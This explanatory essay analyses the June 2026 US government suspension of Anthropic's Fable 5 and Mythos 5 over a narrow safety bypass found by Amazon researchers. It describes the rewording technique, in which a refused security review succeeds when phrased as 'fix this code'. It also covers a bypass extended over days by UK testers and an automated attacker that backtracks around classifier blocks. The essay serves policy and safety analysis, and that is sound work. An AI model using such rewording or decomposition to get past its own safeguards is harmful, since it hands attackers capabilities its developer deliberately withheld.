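# Narrow safety bypasses as grounds for a government order suspending a deployed frontier AI model

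## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, and senior officials had heard about it the day before. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Fable had been publicly available for three days. The department withdrew its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

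*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that many AI security experts think every current model's safeguards can be bypassed in some way and that nobody has a technical fix. Treating any bypass as grounds for suspension would therefore give a government reason to suspend every model, but refusing ever to suspend a model over a bypass would leave it with no response to one that gave strangers a real weapon. Anthropic's account of the affair, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), concedes that in June 2026 governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

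A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability available at the time. Safeguards are the measures its developer takes to keep people from doing harm with it, such as training it to decline dangerous requests or reviewing usage records for abuse. Many developers also run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers in real time and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A safety bypass, which most people in the field call a jailbreak, is a way of prompting the model to do something the safeguards should have blocked. A narrow bypass unlocks one or a few such behaviours, while a universal bypass unlocks a wide range. The behaviours at issue in June concerned computer security. A model that finds a vulnerability (a software flaw that an intruder could use) helps both the programmer who wants to fix it and the intruder who wants to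 write an exploit, the code that puts the flaw to use.

### One model, two releases

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skill. It gave that model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations search their own software for flaws before attackers find them. Herrera and Nolan count 12 launch partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, and about 40 more US software companies that joined soon afterwards.

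On 9 June Anthropic launched the successor in two forms, releasing Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions, and some of the flagged requests are harmless. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Only the safeguards therefore keep public users of Fable 5 from the abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected defenders.

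Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it probably could not rule out even universal bypasses of its safeguards, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch the people using them.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic notified the government several times of Fable's planned release and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company itself claims the government explicitly approved the release. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies inside the Commerce Department had tested the model and cleared it days before launch, in a report that The Irish Times ran as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

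Meanwhile, Amazon's researchers were stress-testing Fable, the public model. They used a series of prompts to get information about software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon had good reason to want Anthropic to succeed, having invested at least $13 billion in it, and took the finding to Anthropic first. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests entirely on its own initiative, since Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

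On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger AI-assisted attacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan, who drew on two sources familiar with Amazon; The Irish Times dates Jassy's conversation with officials to Friday. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

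One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Accounts of this deadline come from people close to the company. The deadline passed with both models still online. On further calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things.

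Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick required a licence to export the two models to any country or transfer them to any foreign national, wherever that person lived. He acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind US controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. He said he did so because he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter and published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

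The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the ban covered foreign nationals on its own staff. The company concluded that it could comply only by cutting off all users. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) includes a log from a script that was sending Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply at 9:57 pm Eastern and an error message at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

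### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday 15 June, the Anthropic team met officials at the Commerce Department, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part. Herrera and Nolan describe the two sides as deadlocked by Tuesday, though contacts continued.

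Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, and only for Mythos. In a letter that day, he dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. This gave more than 100 US companies and government agencies access, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

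On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models altogether. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks" by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report and had made several commitments to cooperate. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose restrictions if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

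Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July, 22 days after its launch. For most of that time, nobody outside Anthropic could use it. By 1 July, a set of US organisations had also regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign.

### Two accounts of 11 and 12 June

The fullest public statement of the government's side came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's former AI czar, who now co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On Saturday 13 June, Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a bypass of the guardrails between Fable and the full hacking ability of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and reluctantly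 issued the order only after Amodei refused on the ground that the bypass was not serious. Sacks considered it grave because, in his view, it let people operate a cyberweapon, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of the safety it had always preached. His account is at least partly second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, which includes this qualification.

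Unnamed officials gave much the same account. According to Nolan's summary of Politico's reporting, senior White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, and Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was a flat no. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

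Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic published its account on the night of the shutdown. The company wrote that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. A source close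 to the company denied to Axios that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

The "verbal evidence" in this statement refers to what the government supplied. According to Anthropic's own documents, the company had also read a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and Amazon had already brought it the finding. Anthropic's first statement did not mention that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw it found. The company disclosed this on 30 June, and maintains that this too was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

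In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before sending the letter, and Anthropic considered the bypass minor and left the model running. The accounts differ on how serious the bypass was, whether Anthropic refused to fix it, and how much warning the company had. Officials describe spending hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic, whereas people on Anthropic's side describe an ultimatum, with no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a national security threat.

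Some of the administration's concerns predated Amazon's report. A few weeks before the launch, officials objected to Mythos access for a foreign telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened export controls then, but a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off the company's access without any such threat. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the June order was also motivated partly by suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

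Anthropic was also in an open dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that a district court set aside one such designation in August and that an appeals court upheld another, under a different statute, on 25 September. Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the June order, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that his department had been right to throw Anthropic out.

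Six days after the shutdown, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical evaluations supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem. Their letter and the conflicting accounts leave open how serious the bypass was, whether it justified halting the model for everyone, and whether the order was lawful and fair to those it bound.

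## What makes a safety bypass narrow

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic called Amazon's finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to David Sacks, it opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos, which would make it about as broad as a bypass of cybersecurity safeguards can get. The disagreement is partly about breadth, which testers can in principle measure by trying one technique on everything the safeguards are supposed to block and counting what gets through.

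A bypass is narrow if it unblocks one or a few harmful tasks and universal if it unblocks a wide range, but Anthropic has not always defined "universal" the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report it published at launch, reserves the word for a technique that unblocks most or all cybersecurity tasks at once. On 30 June Anthropic applied it to a technique that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A technique that got Fable to write every kind of malware, but unblocked nothing else, would arguably be universal under the 30 June definition but not under the launch definition. Lawmakers who used the term would have to choose between the two definitions.

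### What narrowness leaves out

An official cannot judge from a bypass's breadth how much harm the unlocked behaviour can do. A bypass that unlocks only code for sabotaging a water-treatment plant is narrow and grave. If a phrase merely stopped the classifier from flagging harmless questions about firewalls, debugging, old computer viruses and fifty other subjects, the bypass would be broad but would harm nobody. A bypass also does not reliably make a model much less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most capable models keep most of their ability when someone bypasses their safeguards.

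Reliability is separate too. A technique may unlock one behaviour on every attempt, or twenty behaviours on one attempt in fifty.

Novelty, meaning whether the output goes beyond what people can already get from other tools, was the property most often confused with breadth in the June dispute. Anthropic argued both that Amazon's technique unlocked little and that other models could do the same things. Testers can check the first claim by trying the technique on other tasks, but for the second they need to try the same tasks on other models. On 30 June Anthropic named the models it had used for the comparison, but on breadth it gave only its conclusion that the technique had unlocked one borderline behaviour.

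A simple trick that unlocks one behaviour may be easy for anyone to stumble on, though people tend to assume that a narrow bypass must be obscure. Anthropic's officials offered the simplicity of Amazon's method as reassurance, but a simple technique is easier for strangers to rediscover. In its draft scale for rating bypasses, Anthropic scores breadth separately from the attacker's gain, the effort an attack takes and the ease of finding the technique.

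Anthropic has not always kept these properties separate. When an AI researcher posted a supposed bypass of Fable in June, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true bypass would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. The researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it declined in conversation, which left the separate classifiers in place. That is a fair reason to discount the post, but the spokesperson's test also makes severity part of the definition, which excludes harmless bypasses. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would fail that test, yet on 30 June Anthropic counted it as a minor bypass.

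### Where the classifier draws its boundary

Whether something counts as a bypass depends on what the safeguards are meant to block. Fable's classifier has two stages, following a design described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The first stage is a probe, a detector that uses little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which examines both the user's requests and the answers. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

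Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks its automated testers generated, giving extra weight to long tasks. The boundary the classifiers learned therefore only approximates the written policy. They can also take time to act. When Anthropic ran Fable on an exploit-writing benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns.

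After Fable's return, Anthropic published the policy itself, which sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit during a security test | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
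| Low-risk dual use | Finding a vulnerability that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging code | Allow; most blocks are mistakes |

Prohibited work is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Security professionals routinely do high-risk work when a client hires them to break into its systems, and the same work would be a crime without the client's permission. A classifier usually cannot confirm that permission from the text of a request.

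A request to find a vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find the flaw, and low-risk if they can. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a rival company releases a better model, even though Fable has not changed.

Because the classifier makes mistakes, Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless. These requests form the safety margin, which overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but causes more false alarms. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

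The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, though Fable soon answered it normally. The switch came from the biology classifier, which has its own safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the classifier was later adjusted to block far fewer harmless requests. In cybersecurity, refusals of harmless requests at first increased. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, a trade-off noted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Requiring a developer to close a narrow bypass therefore also means more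 refusals for ordinary programmers.

### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic uses this boundary to distinguish three kinds of bypass. In a minor bypass, a request that the classifier should have stopped gets through, but it lies within the safety margin and is very unlikely to be harmful. For example, a user might get Fable to point out a well-known flaw in a piece of code. A narrow harmful bypass goes past the margin and unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, such as writing working ransomware, but nothing else. A universal bypass unlocks many harmful behaviours with the same technique, including writing ransomware, exploits and tools for stealing data.

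Anthropic's three kinds of bypass combine two measurements, how far past the boundary a technique reaches ("minor") and how much it unlocks ("universal"). A technique that unlocked the entire safety margin and nothing beyond it would be both minor and broad, and would not clearly fit any of the three kinds.

Anthropic classed Amazon's finding, and every other bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, as minor. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

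The label "minor" fits the vulnerabilities Fable found better than the exploit code it wrote. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and states that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Judged by the kind of behaviour alone, the code looks closer to a narrow harmful bypass than to a minor one. Anthropic calls it minor mainly on the ground that other models could do the same, which is a point about novelty. It could also argue that proving a flaw is real falls short of building a weapon. Either way, the public accounts describe two behaviours, finding flaws and demonstrating one, which is a much narrower range than Sacks had in mind.

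### Hard cases

Log4Shell was a flaw, disclosed in December 2021, in a logging component built into a vast number of programs. Anthropic imagines someone bypassing a model's safeguards at that time and getting it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. If the technique worked only on that vulnerability, it would be as narrow as a bypass can be, and Anthropic's draft scale would give it zero for breadth, because breadth is a count of behaviours rather than victims. It would still have endangered systems all over the world. The draft allows assessors to raise their overall rating for a new, critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

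Attackers can also combine narrow bypasses. A serious intrusion takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing the exploit, moving through the network and removing the stolen data. An attacker with a separate bypass for each step has most of what a universal bypass would provide, though less conveniently. If an intrusion takes five steps and each bypass works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a single run through all five succeeds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Retrying improves the odds, but each blocked attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker.

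Fable's safeguards have resisted this kind of assembly fairly well. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could break a task into smaller pieces and backtrack whenever the classifier blocked it. The attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of short offensive tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, so the result is weaker evidence about long, realistic attacks.

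An attacker may not need a bypass to assemble something harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released on 1 September, describes ten sessions in which an outside testing firm, Trajectory Labs, obtained answers that were each permissible on their own. Four of the sessions led to a working exploit without any bypass, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have managed about as much unaided. To judge a newly reported narrow bypass properly, an assessor therefore needs to know which others are still open and what an attacker could add from other sources.

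A narrow bypass can become broader within days. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, received the final version of Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Within a few hours, its testers had a bypass that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they had extended it so that the model sometimes carried out several steps of a malicious task. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic published their interim findings.

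Even the early version covered more than one kind of offensive question, so it was not especially narrow in subject, but it was limited in the length of task it could handle. A useful description of a bypass therefore gives its range of subjects and the length of task it can handle, along with a date and the amount of effort behind the test. "Narrow" in a first report describes what testers have shown so far. Whether it also suggests that a wider bypass exists is a separate question that bears on when a government should act.

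A technique that only produces working ransomware is narrow, even if it succeeds every time. Anthropic expects narrow harmful bypasses to usually be of low to moderate severity, because narrowness limits the attacker. This is true for an attacker who needs the model's help at every stage, but narrowness hardly limits a criminal group that has already broken into a hospital's network and lacks only the ransomware.

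### Who decides what counts as one behaviour

The share of behaviours that a bypass unlocks depends on how the list of behaviours is divided. Anthropic's published prohibited and high-risk categories contain 18 entries. A bypass that unlocked only advanced vulnerability finding would cover one of the 18, or about 6 per cent. If Anthropic had split that entry into ten types of vulnerability, the same bypass would cover ten entries in 27, or 37 per cent. The entries also differ greatly in scope. One is "hacking, penetration testing, red teaming, and bug bounties", and a technique that unlocked it alone would open up most of the steps of an intrusion.

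Anthropic's draft scale counts the different targets a technique works on as well as the different tasks. A method that finds one type of flaw in any program is narrow by task but broad by target. Anthropic described Amazon's technique as applied to one codebase, so it is unclear how well the technique would work on other software.

The developer currently writes the list and can revise it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It continued to block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work without the source code. Amazon's researchers could probably get much of what they obtained in June without a bypass today.

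According to the same document, Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which its policy allows, and that the other ten were the sessions built from permissible requests. The two counts differ because Trajectory Labs counted attacks that made progress, while Anthropic counted violations of its own rules. Each count is reasonable for its purpose, but a developer facing suspension has a motive to prefer Anthropic's, and an official defending a suspension has a motive to treat all hacking as a single ability that a bypass either releases or does not.

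Settling the list of tasks before anyone reports a bypass would avoid this problem. Anthropic already does something close to this when it gives outside testers a fixed set of offensive tasks and checks which ones they can complete. If an independent body chose a set of tasks of roughly equal weight, both sides could state a bypass's breadth as a share of the same total. Choosing the tasks would still require judgement, but the body would choose them without knowing whose model the answer would affect.

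### Why developers expect narrow bypasses in every model

At launch, Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out universal bypasses, and it set its classifiers the modest target of withstanding several days of continuous attack by top experts. On 12 June it wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal bypasses and that universal ones will probably turn up eventually. On 30 June it called full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model.

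Outside evidence mostly supports the claim that safeguard failures are inevitable, although a company whose product has just failed a test has an obvious interest in making it. The British testers got their first results within hours. In a public contest run with the security firm Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable's. Anthropic reported that they found no universal bypass and two that each worked on just one task, in both cases a simpler one. The contest barred highly automated attacks, so a determined adversary might have found more.

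The classifier's job is difficult because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing in the same words, and the facts that distinguish them lie outside the conversation. A classifier trained on examples will misclassify some requests, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through. The developer can widen the safety margin, but each increase blocks more harmless requests, and only a setting that blocks all discussion of computer security would miss nothing.

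Anthropic therefore aimed to keep any easy bypass narrow. It also required customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days to help it catch people who used one, though it knew business customers would dislike this requirement. If every deployed model has narrow bypasses, finding one in Fable did not by itself distinguish it from the models that stayed online. Fable could be more dangerous only if the bypass gave access to an ability that those models lacked.

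## How much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do

Anthropic's main defence of Fable was that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. This is a claim about capability gain, meaning what an attacker can do with the bypassed model that they could not do with the best other tools available. One axis of Anthropic's draft severity scale measures much the same thing, and a bypass scores low on it if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can achieve the same result.

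For a single task, the gain is a difference between two probabilities:

G(a, t, d) = P(attacker a completes task t with the bypassed model) − P(attacker a completes task t with the best other tools on date d)

The gain from a bypass cannot fall below zero, because the attacker still has every other tool. But it can vary greatly by attacker, task and date. The invented figures below give each attacker's chance of success with the best other tools alone and with a bypassed model as well.

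| Attacker | Writing an exploit for a published flaw | Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a major browser |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% → 30% (gain of 25 points) | 0% → 1% (gain of 1 point) |
| Skilled criminal | 70% → 80% (gain of 10 points) | 5% → 25% (gain of 20 points) |
| State hacking service | 98% → 99% (gain of 1 point) | 70% → 80% (gain of 10 points) |

In this example, the novice gains most on the easy task and the skilled criminal on the hard one. The state service gains little on the easy task because its staff can already do the work. The model might let the same staff attack many more targets, but a success rate per task does not measure that gain. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as the feared user, and such agencies probably have better alternatives to the model than any other attacker does.

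The date matters because the alternatives improve. If someone released a free model that let the novice exploit published flaws 28% of the time, the bypass's gain on that task would fall from 25 percentage points to 2, even if the bypass and the bypassed model stayed the same.

### Amazon's findings on other models

Anthropic checked its claim by testing other models on the problems from Amazon's report. It reported on 30 June that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the report's single exploit demonstration. Anthropic listed eight: Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

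If Fable's classifiers had caught Amazon's prompts, they would have passed the researchers to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could find the same flaws.

Katie Moussouris, the security executive who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, gives a fuller account of the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

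Moussouris concluded that this was normal defensive work, not a bypass. She thought Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software. She also expected many foreign models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match Fable and Mythos within months.

Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may well be the same thing. To test a repair, a programmer typically feeds the program the input that used to break it and checks that the program no longer breaks. The same script, run on an unrepaired copy, demonstrates the attack. Moussouris therefore goes too far in denying that there was a bypass, since Fable refused the request when it was stated openly and complied when it was reworded. Her judgement that the output was routine does not depend on whether there was a bypass.

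She was well informed but not neutral. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she signed the open letter against the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said he had also reviewed the research and reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot quotes him as seeing "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that would justify such a reaction.

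The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, tested Fable's safeguards both before and after Anthropic retrained them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic reported this without figures, on the day the department lifted its controls. The judgement is also about how hard the safeguards are to get past, and a model with strong safeguards could still be very dangerous if someone did get past them.

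### The limits of a test on easy flaws

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were nothing new, but much weaker evidence about what the same technique could produce on other software. The flaws Anthropic reviewed were, by its own description, minor and relatively simple, so weaker models could find them too. According to Anthropic's launch system card, Fable performs about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger. If someone applied the "fix this code" request to a program with a very subtle flaw, and the classifiers again did not trigger, the answer would come from a model with Mythos-level ability.

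A similar problem had already misled people comparing Mythos Preview, the April predecessor, with GPT-5.5. A day before the order, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that the two models had looked about equal partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. Newer, harder benchmarks then exposed a large gap in their ability to write exploits. Amazon's single exploit demonstration also cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one, because even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce it.

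Anthropic's summary also leaves out speed and scale. It says the other models "could" find the flaws, without giving the number of attempts, the cost or the amount of human help. Suppose Fable found a type of flaw in half its attempts and a rival found it in one in fifty. Both could find it, but an attacker who tried each model once on a thousand vulnerable programs would find about 500 flaws with Fable and 20 with the rival.

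Finding a publicly catalogued flaw is also weaker evidence that a model can discover flaws, because the model may be reproducing a description from its training data. Amazon's researchers avoided this problem with the flaws they planted in new code, but Anthropic did not report those results separately.

A more informative experiment would use a set of difficult, undisclosed flaws. Testers would give bypassed Fable and each of the other models the same budget, then count the flaws each model found and the working exploits it wrote. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, would show roughly the most that any bypass of Fable could yield. Amazon's researchers ran their prompts on Mythos and Opus as well as Fable, but neither Moussouris nor Anthropic reported each model's results separately.

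### What a wider bypass would have released

David Sacks based his case for the order on the barrier between Fable and the full hacking ability of Mythos, not on the particular flaws in Amazon's report. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past that barrier, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

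Sacks's case can be made stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown with a separate bypass that a limited technique can be extended within days. Officials could not know how far Amazon's technique could be extended, or whether a hostile service had already extended it. On this view, the gain to attackers that Amazon had demonstrated was only the minimum, and officials had to consider the expected gain, including the chance that the safeguards would fail further.

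A test built by the security firm Irregular gives a rough measure of how much a bypass could have helped attackers. It requires a model to carry out an attack scenario from beginning to end. Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of runs and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 per cent, according to Anthropic figures collected by Epoch AI. A complete failure of Fable's safeguards would therefore have given an attacker who otherwise had Opus 4.8 a gain of about 20 percentage points on this test. If officials thought there was a 10 per cent chance of such a failure before Anthropic could react, the expected gain was 2 points, and at 50 per cent it was 10. On this reading, much of the dispute between the government and Anthropic was about that probability.

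Officials may also have had in mind a frightening claim that Mythos broke into almost all of the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. TechSpot dates that briefing to 11 June, the day before the order, and notes that no government agency had confirmed the claim. After Warner's quotation spread online as a story about Mythos hacking the NSA, the journalist who first reported it called that version false. Tom's Hardware explains that the break-in happened during an authorised internal test that paired Mythos with other tools. The story is poor evidence that Mythos made the testers more capable, because nobody has said how far they would have got with the other tools alone.

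Epoch AI's review is better evidence of how far the underlying model exceeded its rivals. Epoch AI assessed exploiting flaws separately from finding them, and reached different conclusions about each. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, also reports a marked improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

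The advantage in finding flaws is much less certain. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline, which coincided with the release of Mythos Preview. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer one probably helped more by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious.

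The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them weakens part of each side's case. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was flaw-finding, where Mythos-level ability may add little even on difficult software, and this favours Anthropic. Their one piece of exploit code was easy for other models to reproduce, but the underlying model had a real lead in exploitation. The security specialists who signed the open letter said Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They were probably right about finding flaws, but Epoch's results are hard to reconcile with their claim about exploitation.

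The government still needs a reason to think that this particular technique would work beyond what it has been shown to do. A request to repair code naturally reveals flaws, since a model has to find a fault before it can fix it. It is harder to see how the same request would produce a chain of exploits against a bank, because repairing code doesn't require one. Officials could have checked by trying the technique on harder targets, since the Commerce Department reportedly had staff who knew the model from testing it before launch.

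### How the gain shrinks with time

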